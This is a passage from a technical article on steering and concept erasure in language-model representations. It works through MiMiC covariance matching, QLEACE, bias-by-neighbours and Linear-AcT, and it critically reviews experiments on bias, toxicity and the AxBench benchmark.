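| Translation and the shear $(u_1, u_2) \mapsto (u_1 + u_2,\, u_2)$ | yes | 5.00 |
| MiMiC with $-A$ in place of $A$ | yes | 13.47 |

The last edit gives class 0 exactly the right mean and covariance but sends every point to the opposite side of the new mean.

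A more obvious method is to whiten the source class and then give it the target's covariance, using the matrix $\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_0^{-1/2}$. This gives the same result as MiMiC when the two classes have the same principal axes. Otherwise it includes a rotation that the constraint doesn't require. If class 0 had variances 4 and 1 and no correlation, the mean squared change from reshaping would be 0.84 with this method and 0.79 with MiMiC.

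When the covariances are equal, the middle factor of the formula is $(\Sigma_0^2)^{1/2} = \Sigma_0$, so $A$ is the identity and MiMiC reduces to the translation by $\delta$, as in the original running example. Unlike the matrix in LEACE, $A$ is invertible under the assumptions of the proposition, so the edit doesn't collapse any direction. The edit still depends on the label because it applies only to the source class.

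### Two claims about optimal transport

*Optimal transport* is the study of how to turn one distribution into another at the least average cost. An *optimal transport map* moves each source point so that the moved points have exactly the target distribution, at the lowest average cost of any such map. The cost here is the squared Euclidean distance each point moves. A transport map does not always exist. Quirke and Belrose give the example of a distribution concentrated at a single point, which no function can turn into a normal distribution. A more general formulation allows the mass at one point to be split among several, and Singh and colleagues use it to define what they call the Earth Mover's distance.

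They also restate Martin Knott and Cyril Smith's 1984 theorem that the MiMiC map is the optimal transport map from one class to the other if both are normally distributed. This follows from the argument above. An affine map keeps a normal class normal, and a normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so MiMiC carries class 0 exactly onto class 1. Any other transport map must also match class 1's mean and covariance, so it cannot have a lower transport cost.

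For any source distribution with finite variances and full-rank covariance, the map produces the target mean and covariance at the least possible transport cost. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) state the theorem in this generality in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. The theorem does not guarantee that the edited class has the same distribution as the target, which requires a further condition. Quirke and Belrose cite a lemma showing that the transport cost between two classes is at least the cost between normal distributions with the same means and covariances, and that the two costs are equal only if the MiMiC map carries one class onto the other.

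Normal classes meet this condition, and so do the two rings discussed earlier, although they are far from normal.

A small example shows how the stronger claim can fail. Suppose class 0 is spread equally over the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ and class 1 over $(\pm\sqrt 2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt 2)$. Both classes have mean zero and identity covariance, so MiMiC changes nothing, even though the classes share no points. Rotating class 0 by 45 degrees would match them exactly, but MiMiC never rotates. No quadratic predictor does better than a constant here, but the fourth-degree expression $x_1^2x_2^2$ equals 1 on class 0 and 0 on class 1. For other pairs of classes, only a nonlinear map can match them exactly.

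### From quadratic steering to quadratic erasure

The same formula extends erasure to quadratic predictors. The guarantee requires all classes to have the same mean and covariance but leaves open which ones. QLEACE, the label-dependent eraser of Quirke and Belrose, chooses the pair that makes the overall edit smallest. The shared mean is the overall mean, as in LEACE. The shared covariance $S$ is the unique positive definite solution of

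$$S = \sum_c P(Z = c)\left(S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_c\,S^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

An iterative algorithm finds $S$, and QLEACE then applies the MiMiC formula to every class, with this shared mean and covariance as the target. If the classes are normal, this maps them all to their *barycentre*, the distribution with the smallest average transport cost from them.

With two classes, we can place QLEACE and MiMiC in one family, as we did with erasure and steering by translation. Let $C$ be the mean squared change that MiMiC makes to class 0. Move every class 0 point a fraction $t$ of the way to its MiMiC image, and every class 1 point a fraction $1 - t$ of the way back along the inverse map. The means and covariances then agree for every $t$ between 0 and 1, and if $p$ is the share of class 1, the edit costs

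$$C\left[\,p(1-p) + (t-p)^2\,\right].$$

This is the earlier expression with $C$ in place of $\|\delta\|^2$. Setting $t = p$ gives QLEACE, and $t = 1$ gives MiMiC. With equally common classes and the round class 0, QLEACE costs 1.13 and MiMiC costs 2.26. QLEACE gives both classes the covariance

$$S \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.42 & 0.47 \\ 0.47 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is slightly less spread out than the plain average of the two covariances, which has 1.5 and 1 on the diagonal.

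Doing quadratic erasure without labels can make a useful affine edit impossible, whereas for linear erasure it made the edit larger. A single affine map for all inputs must satisfy $A(\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0)A^\top = 0$ as well as $A\delta = 0$. The rings of radius 1 and 3 have covariances $0.5I$ and $4.5I$, so the first condition becomes $4AA^\top = 0$. Only $A = 0$ satisfies this, so the map sends every input to the same point.

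Quirke and Belrose therefore also propose ALF-QLEACE, an approximate version that needs no labels. It applies LEACE and then projects out directions in which some class covariance differs most from the average, which leaves some quadratic information in the data. When they trained image classifiers on the edited data, ALF-QLEACE usually hindered learning less than LEACE alone. They suspected that the extra projections partly normalise the data and so make it easier to learn from, but a follow-up test with standardised images was ambiguous. QLEACE can also reveal the label to a network during training, so they recommend caution with all the quadratic methods and consider LEACE the reliable choice for making a feature harder to learn.

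### Expected bias by neighbours

Representations can cluster by class even when a linear probe finds nothing. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg raised this objection to debiased word vectors in 2019 and called the effect *bias by neighbours*. Singh and colleagues define an average version of it, comparing the distance between two members of the source class with the distance between a member of each class. If $X_0$ and $X_0'$ are independent draws from class 0 and $X_1$ is an independent draw from class 1, the *expected bias by neighbours* is

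$$\mathcal{B} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X_0 - X_0'\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|X_0 - X_1\|^2\,\Big|.$$

Their Proposition 4.3 says that $\mathcal{B}$ is zero after MiMiC, whatever the distribution of the classes. The proof takes two lines. For independent vectors, the expected squared distance is the sum of their total variances plus the squared distance between their means:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X_0 - X_0'\|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|X_0 - X_1\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 + \|\delta\|^2.$$

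Subtracting gives

$$\mathcal{B} = \big|\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0 - \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 - \|\delta\|^2\,\big|.$$

After MiMiC, the means and covariances agree, so $\delta = 0$, the two total variances cancel and $\mathcal{B} = 0$.

The formula also shows that equal means and equal total variances are enough for the result, whatever the correlations. With the round class 0, $\mathcal{B}$ is $|2 - 3 - 4| = 5$ before any edit and 1 after the translation. MiMiC brings it to zero, but so does translating class 0 and enlarging it by a factor of $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ in every direction. The enlargement adds 0.10 to the mean squared distance that points move, compared with 0.53 for the reshaping in MiMiC. The enlargement leaves class 0 round and class 1 elongated, so a quadratic classifier can still tell them apart.

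$\mathcal{B}$ can be zero even when the means differ. If class 0 has total variance 6, class 1 has total variance 2 and the means are 2 apart, then $\mathcal{B} = |6 - 2 - 4| = 0$. Swapping the classes gives 8 for the same data, because the definition measures distances from the source class only. Requiring $\mathcal{B}$ to be zero in both directions is equivalent to requiring equal means and equal total variances.

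More importantly, an average over all pairs of points doesn't show which points are close together. In the example with two sets of four points, $\mathcal{B}$ is zero, but if each location holds many inputs, every input's nearest neighbours share its location and class. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that local neighbourhoods may still encode the concept after the edit, and measure this separately in their experiments.

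### Estimating the covariances

Matching means requires estimating one number per coordinate for each class. Matching covariances as well requires another $d(d+1)/2$ numbers per class, where $d$ is the length of the representation. That is 295,296 numbers for $d = 768$ and about 8.4 million for $d = 4{,}096$, the size of the representations in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. He and colleagues point out that an eraser's guarantee holds for the data used to fit it, but not automatically for new data. This limitation matters more when matching covariances because there are more numbers to estimate.

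The formula fails if the source class has too few examples. The covariance of $n$ examples has rank at most $n - 1$, so it has no inverse when $n \le d$. In *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, a thesis that expands on the steering paper, Singh (2025) reports that to fix this, the experiments added $10^{-5}$ to the diagonal of the matrix for reducing bias and $10^{-7}$ for reducing toxicity.

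Such a term makes the inverse exist but can make the map unstable. Suppose the source examples do not vary along some principal axis, while the target class has variance 1 along it. With $10^{-5}$ added to the source variance, the map stretches this axis by a factor of $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}} \approx 316$, and with $10^{-7}$ by about 3,162. This does not affect the examples used for fitting, because they all have the same coordinate on that axis, but a new input that differs slightly from them along it ends up far from them. A larger term would limit the stretching but make the match less exact.

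Having more examples than dimensions isn't enough to solve the problem. If the true covariance is the identity and there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the variances along the principal axes of a large sample will range from about 0.09 to 2.9 instead of all being 1, by standard results on random matrices. A map fitted to two such samples from the same distribution would stretch and shrink many directions because of sampling noise alone.

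*Shrinkage* reduces this error by averaging the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, such as a multiple of the identity, which pulls extreme variances towards the middle. Belrose and colleagues used it in their image experiments, where they had only one to three times as many examples as dimensions. They also assembled a dataset with 20,000 images per class to get better estimates. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 coordinates, so each covariance matrix has about 150 million entries. Memory use grows with $d^2$ and computing time with $d^3$. In early experiments with high-resolution images, the standard software for decomposing matrices crashed.

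Another option is to reduce the dimension first. Singh and colleagues cut their Llama 2 vectors to 768 coordinates before training classifiers, using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. This suits a classifier that receives only the shortened vectors. In a running model, however, later layers need the full vector, and an edit confined to the retained directions would leave any class differences in the other directions unchanged.

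### Giving images the statistics of another class

Matching means and covariances is useful for steering only if the network then treats the edited inputs as members of the target class. Belrose and colleagues tested this with images, as part of a study of how neural networks learn. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, had found that networks first classify inputs by simple statistics such as means and covariances and use more complex ones only later in training. If so, a network early in training should mistake images edited to match another class's mean and covariance for members of that class.

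For each dataset, the researchers turned every image into one long vector and computed the mean and covariance of each class. They used the MiMiC formula to build a map from each class to every other class, which makes 90 maps for ten classes. They then tested networks on the edited images at many stages of training on the original images, and counted an answer as correct if it named the target class. An ineffective edit would score far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network would keep naming the original class.

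On CIFAR-10, all the networks scored well above 10% at some point. ConvNeXt peaked at over 40% after 1,024 of its 65,536 training steps. As training continued, the networks became less sensitive to the edit, and accuracy often fell below 10% by the end. The decline was small on very simple datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances describe those images well.

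The edited images met the constraints on mean and covariance equally well throughout training, and only the network changed. So equal means and covariances alone do not determine how a network responds to an edited input. A fully trained network can use other differences that the edit does not remove.

This is weaker evidence about steering language models, because the researchers edited pixels rather than hidden representations. An edited image passes through the whole network, which has many nonlinear steps that can pick up what remains of the original class. A representation edited in a late layer passes through fewer, so matching means and covariances may work better there. Belrose and colleagues also studied language models, but they used synthetic text generated from the frequencies of short token sequences and did not edit activations.

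## Tests of mean matching and covariance matching

Singh and colleagues tested both steering maps on language models. In two experiments, they edited the representations fed to a classifier to reduce its gender or dialect bias. In a third, they edited a model's representations during text generation to make the output less toxic. The models they used, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, came out between 2018 and 2023, and newer ones may respond differently. Later studies have mostly tested a simpler variant of mean matching, which adds the difference in means to every token's representation, and have often compared it with prompting.

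### Gender bias in predicting professions

The first experiment used Bios, a collection of short biographies from the web, each with a gender label and one of 28 professions. The researchers turned each biography into a vector, edited the vectors, and trained logistic regression to predict the profession from the result. They measured bias by the *true-positive-rate gap*. For a profession $y$, this is the difference between the shares of men and women in that profession whom the classifier assigns to it:

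$$\text{gap}(y) = P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{man},\, Y = y) - P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{woman},\, Y = y).$$

If a classifier recognises 60% of male nurses and 80% of female nurses, the gap for nurses is $-0.2$. Squaring the 28 gaps, averaging them and taking the square root gives one number for the whole classifier.

Both steering maps moved the male biographies towards the female ones, though the direction seemed to matter little in preliminary experiments. Applying the maps requires identifying the male biographies, so the researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict gender from the representation. It was correct for 96.8% of the biographies in the development set. If it errs equally often for both genders, mean matching leaves about 6% of the original difference between the male and female means.

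| Edit | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama-2-7B: gap | Llama-2-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.799 | 0.168 | 0.676 | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 | 0.093 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.795 |
| Mean matching | 0.141 | 0.797 | 0.094 | 0.670 | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.093 | 0.785 | 0.070 | 0.660 | 0.085 | 0.783 |

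LEACE and mean matching get almost the same score. We should expect this, because both make the class means equal, and the classifier is trained afterwards, so it can adapt to wherever the means end up. LEACE is more convenient for this purpose because it doesn't require guessing anyone's gender.

Both methods reduced the gap by only 3% to 12% in BERT and Llama 2, but nearly halved it in GPT-2. Covariance matching reduced the gap by about 40% in BERT and Llama 2 and by 58% in GPT-2, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A post-processing method by Ruicheng Xian and colleagues, which adjusts a classifier's predictions, lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on BERT and GPT-2 and reduced the gap less than covariance matching did. It did not converge on Llama 2.

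### Why equal means leave a gap

The true-positive-rate gap compares men and women within a profession, while mean matching equalises their average representations over all professions. When profession and gender are correlated, these are different requirements, and meeting one can violate the other.

Suppose there are only surgeons and nurses, and equally many men and women. Surgeons make up 80% of the men and 20% of the women. For both genders, one coordinate of the representation is normally distributed with a mean of 1 for surgeons and $-1$ for nurses, and a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold at 0 correctly classifies 98% of surgeons of either gender, so the gap is zero.

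The overall means still differ, at 0.6 for men and $-0.6$ for women, because most of the men are surgeons. Mean matching therefore moves every man down by 1.2, so male surgeons now average $-0.2$ while female surgeons still average 1. A newly trained classifier puts its threshold at $-0.6$, by symmetry. It correctly classifies 79% of the male surgeons and nearly all of the female ones, a gap of 21 percentage points that did not exist before the edit. This is the conflict that He and colleagues proved for chest tubes and collapsed lungs. In a real representation, hundreds of other coordinates help to distinguish surgeons from nurses, which is probably why the edits reduced accuracy so little on Bios.

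Even equal means within each profession would not guarantee equal true-positive rates, because those rates also depend on the spread of the scores. If male and female surgeons both score 1 above the threshold on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 for men and 2 for women, the classifier recognises 98% of the men and 69% of the women. Covariance matching can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee equal rates either, because it equalises the covariances over all professions together and not within each one. The improvement in the table is an empirical result, fairly consistent across three models.

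### Who the neighbours are

Singh and colleagues also checked whether biographies still clustered by gender after each edit. They drew 1,000 biographies at random, found up to 128 nearest neighbours of each by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and counted how many neighbours had the same gender as the original biography. After covariance matching, roughly 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender. Mean matching was less effective.

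The paper takes 52% as the chance level because 52% of the biographies describe men. That is right for a male biography, but a female one would have 48% female neighbours by chance. Averaged over all biographies, the chance level is $0.52^2 + 0.48^2$, or 50.1%. So the result is about two points above chance, which is still close.

The researchers describe this result as in line with their theorem on expected bias by neighbours. The theorem concerns only averages over all pairs of points, so it did not guarantee this result. The neighbour test is therefore more informative than a confirmation of the theorem would be.

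### Two dialects and a controlled correlation

In Bios, the correlation between gender and profession comes from the web data. The second experiment controls the correlation between dialect and sentiment. It uses tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, each labeled positive or negative based on its emojis. Every subset of the data is half in each dialect and half positive, but the subsets differ in $p$, the share of the African-American English tweets that are positive. At $p = 0.5$, dialect carries no information about sentiment, and at $p = 0.95$, a classifier could label 95% of the tweets correctly from dialect alone.

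The researchers represented each tweet by the last hidden state of Llama-2-7B, moved the Standard American English tweets towards the others, and trained logistic regression to predict sentiment. Three of the ten values of $p$ show the pattern:

| $p$ | Gap: no edit | Gap: mean | Gap: mean and covariance | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: mean | Accuracy: mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
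| 0.50 | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.838 |
| 0.80 | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| 0.95 | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.907 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

Without an edit, the gap grows with the correlation. Singh and colleagues write that their maps "completely removed" this dependency. That is nearly true up to $p = 0.9$, since the gap stays at about 0.05 or below with no clear trend, but the gap rises again at 0.95.

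The paper also calls the effect on accuracy moderate, which is hard to reconcile with these appendix figures, where accuracy drops by 26 points at the strongest correlation. Part of that drop comes from losing a shortcut, since the unedited classifier could use dialect to predict sentiment. But the same classifier reaches 84.5% at $p = 0.5$, where there is no shortcut, so roughly 20 of the 26 points reflect a loss of information about sentiment itself. (The main text gives other accuracies, a fall from 75.9% to 75.1% at $p = 0.5$ and to 63.5% at $p = 0.95$.)

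We can see where it goes with a simple model. Suppose a change of dialect shifts the average representation by a vector $d$, and a change from negative to positive sentiment shifts it by $s$. A share $p$ of the African-American English tweets is positive and a share $1 - p$ of the others, so the difference in means between the dialects is

$$\delta = d + (2p - 1)\,s.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is just $d$, and the edit removes only dialect. At $p = 0.95$ it is $d + 0.9s$. Adding it to the negative tweets in Standard American English moves them nine tenths of the way to the positive tweets in the other dialect. These two groups make up 95% of the data, and after the edit they nearly overlap. Matching covariances as well cannot undo this, and the two maps performed about equally in the experiment.

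The obvious remedy is to estimate $\delta$ on data where the concept is uncorrelated with whatever the edit should preserve. This works here because sentiment labels are available, but it helps less with attributes that have no labels.

### Toxicity in generated text

In the third experiment, the researchers used GPT-2 large to generate text. They fitted both maps on a balanced set of online comments with human toxicity labels, using the hidden state at the last token of each comment. During generation, they edited the last hidden representation at each step only when it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. This simple rule worked better than a trained classifier.

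The model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Perspective API, a commercial service, estimated how likely a human reader would be to find each continuation toxic. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over the prompts. The researchers describe *toxicity probability* as the share of continuations that score above 0.5. They measured fluency by the *perplexity* of the continuations under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Perplexity is higher when the text is harder to predict. The last column below gives the edited model's own perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, to show how much the edit damaged ordinary language modelling.

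| Edit | Applied to | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean matching | states nearer the toxic mean | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean and covariance matching | states nearer the toxic mean | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean matching | all states | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
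| Mean and covariance matching | all states | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

Both maps reduce toxicity, and covariance matching reduces it more, but some methods that involve extra training do better than either. DExperts, which guides the model with two others, one fine-tuned on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, reaches an expected maximum toxicity of 0.21 with a perplexity of 27.2. Goodtriever, which retrieves labelled examples while generating, reaches 0.22 with a perplexity of 27.1. Covariance matching performs about as well as DAPT, which continues the model's training on non-toxic text and reaches 0.27 with a perplexity of 30.3.

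Singh and colleagues suggest a reason for the shortfall: they fitted the maps on last tokens and applied them at every step. The last token of a finished comment and a token in the middle of a sentence have different statistics, so the means and covariances in the formulas may be the wrong ones for most of the states being edited. We can work out what this does to each map. Mean matching adds the same $\delta$ whatever the state. MiMiC sends a state $x$ to

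$$x + \delta + (A - I)(x - \mu_0).$$

If mid-sentence states from toxic text average $m$ instead of $\mu_0$, MiMiC adds an unwanted displacement of $(A - I)(m - \mu_0)$, which makes it more sensitive to the mismatch than mean matching. The researchers did not refit the maps on mid-sentence tokens, so their diagnosis is plausible but untested. They also list the maps' linearity as a limitation.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is applied. GPT-2 multiplies its last hidden representation by a matrix $U$ to get a score for every possible next token. If the edit comes after the final normalisation, adding $\delta$ to the representation adds the same vector $U\delta$ to these scores whenever mean matching is applied, regardless of context. Mean matching then works much like a weighted list of words to favour or avoid. The additional term in MiMiC depends on $x$, so its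 adjustments can vary with context.

### Editing some states or all of them

The last two rows of the table come from an ablation in an appendix. Covariance matching on all states gives the lowest toxicity of any method in the comparison, including DExperts. The researchers left it out of their main results because it more than doubles the perplexity on WikiText-2.

This happens because MiMiC reshapes class 0 to match class 1, so applying it to class 1 distorts a class that already has the target shape. In the earlier example with a round class 0, it would change the covariance of class 1 from $\Sigma_1$ to $\Sigma_1^2$ and raise its total variance from 3 to 7. A translation applied to the wrong class only moves it too far, so the WikiText-2 perplexity rises by about one point.

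In the same table, mean matching on all states scores 0.28 and 0.11 on toxicity, and selective covariance matching scores 0.29 and 0.09. Mean matching on all states produces slightly less fluent text but degrades performance on WikiText-2 slightly less. So on this model, the common practice of adding one vector to every state does about as well as the more complex selective covariance matching.

Work on newer models supports applying edits selectively, at least for simple edits. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the strength of an edit to each input and tests this on Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At any given level of toxicity, the scaled edits left the model with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and lower perplexity than the same edits applied unconditionally. With scaling, contrastive activation addition (CAA), which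 steers with a difference in means, outperformed the best unscaled method. *LinEAS* (2025) found that unscaled CAA degraded recent small models too much for their toxicity results to be meaningful, since random sentences are not toxic either.

Covariance matching seems to have been tested little on newer models. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) includes both maps as baselines for reducing toxicity, but again on GPT-2 large. It is therefore unclear whether MiMiC's advantage over mean matching carries over to current models, which have longer vectors and larger covariance matrices.

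### AxBench: good at detecting, poor at steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test of difference-in-means steering. It compares the method with prompting, fine-tuning and other edits for 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gives each steered answer 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

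Averaged over both models and two layers of each, prompting scored 0.894 and difference in means scored 0.239. Features from sparse autoencoders, which decompose representations into a large dictionary of directions, scored 0.165. Difference in means was better than prompting at detecting a concept in text, however, with an average AUROC of 0.942 compared with 0.929.

The same vector can be very good at recognising a concept and very bad at producing it, because steering depends on the rest of the network turning the moved vector into sensible text about the concept. Detection only requires the projections of the two classes onto $\delta$ to be in the right order.

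AxBench's version of the method follows the usual practice of adding a vector to every token (here a unit vector scaled by a tuned strength), so it does not test Proposition 4.1. The method's low score is stronger evidence against that practice than against conditional mean matching, which AxBench did not include.

The prompting result looks solid. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reproduced it on the larger Gemma model with its own steering prompts, scoring 1.079 against the original 1.075. The choice of concepts is more disputable. They come from sparse autoencoder features, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that these are often very fine-grained and that the evaluation prompts are a general sample, not designed to test each concept. The ranking of the other methods has also changed. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), selecting autoencoder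 features by their effect on the output nearly triples their score.

### Imitating what a prompt does

Since prompting steers so well, an edit might do better by copying its effect on the representations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this effect by generating an answer with a steering prompt, feeding the same answer to the model without the prompt, and taking the difference between the two sets of activations. The differences were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so adding the same vector at every token imitates prompting poorly.

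Their replacement adds a vector $z$ by an amount that depends on the state:

$$x \mapsto x + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)\,z.$$

Without the maximum, this would be an affine map of the same form as LEACE for two classes. Cutting the score off at zero lets the edit leave some tokens entirely alone. Heyman and Vandeputte train $w$, $b$ and $z$ so that the edited activations resemble those under the prompt. Their results on AxBench, at layer 20 unless the edit covers all layers, make it possible to separate the form of the edit from the choice of vector:

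| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant vector, trained to imitate prompting | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Token-dependent, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-dependent, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

On the larger model, training the vector nearly triples the score, even though the edit is still a translation at the same layer. Most of the weakness of difference-in-means steering there therefore comes from the choice of vector rather than the restriction to translations. The difference-in-means vector matches the means with the smallest movement in the least-squares sense, but training on an objective that depends on the model's later computation produces a better vector. Letting the steering strength vary by token adds nothing at a single layer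 of this model, although it helps elsewhere.

Results are similar for personality traits such as sycophancy. Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at the strength where their answers were as coherent as those from prompting. On a trait scale from 0 to 100, difference in means scored 29 on Llama-3.2-3B, 30 on Llama-3.1-8B and 35 on Qwen2.5-7B. On the same models, prompting scored 92, 96 and 72, and the token-dependent edit at all layers scored 93, 96 and 84.

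### Counting the side effects

These results revise AxBench's conclusion, because an activation edit can now beat prompting on the benchmark's own score. That advantage may not hold once side effects are counted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of the same two Gemma models and measured side effects, including changes in mathematical ability, knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. Edits computed directly from class statistics, such as difference in means, generally had a worse trade-off than trained ones.

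The table below shows the reported changes for the smaller model relative to no steering, on the scales from 0 to 2. The last two columns show results for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, after training in English.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
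| Token-dependent, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Difference in means raises the concept score by 0.31 and lowers relevance by about as much. In other languages the concept gain is the same, but the losses more than double. A vector estimated on English text evidently still points towards the concept in other languages, but its other effects do more harm there.

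The claim of "no more side effects on average" depends on how the average is weighted, and Yang and colleagues weight eleven measures equally by default. The trained edit and prompting are better seen as a trade-off, since the edit has a stronger effect and prompting has fewer side effects. Difference in means is worse than prompting on every measure in the table. Its one practical advantage is that it keeps a relatively large share of its effect with few training examples, whereas the token-dependent edit and LoRA need more data.

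## Transport maps for concepts with several clusters or unusual shapes

A difference in means describes a concept well only if the representations that express it form a single cluster. Toxic comments, for example, include threats, obscenities and attacks on groups of people. If each kind occupies its own region, the mean of the toxic class may lie where there are no toxic comments. Several recent methods use optimal transport to handle such classes, but they lose some of the guarantees that mean and covariance matching provide.

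### Two clusters on each side

Suppose the source class consists of two equally common round clusters, centred at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the target class consists of two more such clusters, centred at $(6, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. All four have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate. The class means are $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$, and almost no points lie near either mean. Adding $\delta = (4, 0)$ moves the source clusters to $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$. The means now agree, so linear guardedness holds, but each shifted source cluster lies between the two target clusters, with its centre ten standard deviations from that of the nearer one.

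MiMiC comes closer. It sends the centre of the upper cluster to about $(5.67, 0.94)$, near its counterpart at $(6, 1)$, but it also stretches each cluster horizontally, to a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 0.2. Another affine map, $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (4 + x_1 + 2x_2,\, x_2)$, would place both centres exactly, so affine maps can in principle handle two clusters. They cannot always handle three, because source clusters that are evenly spaced along a line stay evenly spaced under any affine map, even if the targets are not.

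### Linear-AcT: a separate line for each coordinate

In one dimension, the map that turns one distribution into another with the least movement keeps the points in order. It sends the lowest source value to the lowest target value, the median to the median, and so on through every percentile. This works for distributions of any shape, including those with several peaks. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to each coordinate separately. Storing a full percentile curve for each activation would take too much memory, so the paper's method, *Linear-AcT*, replaces each curve with a straight line.

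To fit one coordinate, they run equally many source and target texts through the model and average the coordinate over the tokens of each text. They then sort the two lists of averages, pair them by rank, and fit a line $\omega a + \beta$ by least squares. If $\tilde a_{(i)}$ and $\tilde b_{(i)}$ are the sorted source and target values minus their means $m_a$ and $m_b$, then

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a.$$

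The paper prints the squared target deviations in the denominator, which does not give the least-squares solution. For source values 0, 1, 2 and target values 1, 5, 6, the least-squares slope is 2.5 and the shift is 1.5, so the map sends the source values to 1.5, 4 and 6.5.

A strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 blends the original value with the transported one, $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda(\omega a + \beta)$. When the goal is to reduce a concept, the method leaves a value unchanged if it lies outside the range of source values seen during fitting. This *support limit* prevents a steep map from moving extreme values far outside the model's normal range. But the range comes from averages over whole texts, which vary less than single tokens, so the limit probably leaves many ordinary tokens unchanged too. The method fits the maps for different layers in sequence, as in concept scrubbing, with all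 earlier maps applied.

The slope also equals $r\,\sigma_b/\sigma_a$, where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the two lists and $r$ is the correlation between the sorted values. In the small example, $\sigma_b/\sigma_a$ is 2.65 and $r$ is 0.94. Linear-AcT therefore matches each coordinate's mean exactly, but matches its variance only if the two distributions have the same shape up to shifting and scaling. In one dimension, MiMiC's slope is $\sigma_b/\sigma_a$, which always matches the variance.

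Linear-AcT loses more because it scales each coordinate separately by a positive number, which leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. It therefore cannot give the source class the target's correlations. In the earlier example with a round class 0, it produces the right variances, 2 and 1, but a correlation of 0 instead of 0.71, which a quadratic classifier can detect.

Linear-AcT does worse on the two-cluster example. The horizontal target depends on which cluster a point belongs to, and only the vertical coordinate shows this. Linear-AcT can't use that information to set the horizontal position because it maps each coordinate separately. It fits a slope of about 8.6 to the horizontal noise, which leaves both clusters centred at $x_1 = 4$ and spreads them across the gap with a standard deviation of 1.7. MiMiC gets the centres nearly right because its off-diagonal entries let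 $x_2$ influence how far $x_1$ moves. The advantage of Linear-AcT is that it needs only 4,608 numbers per layer for the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma-2-2B, while a full matrix has 5.3 million entries and requires inverting an estimated covariance.

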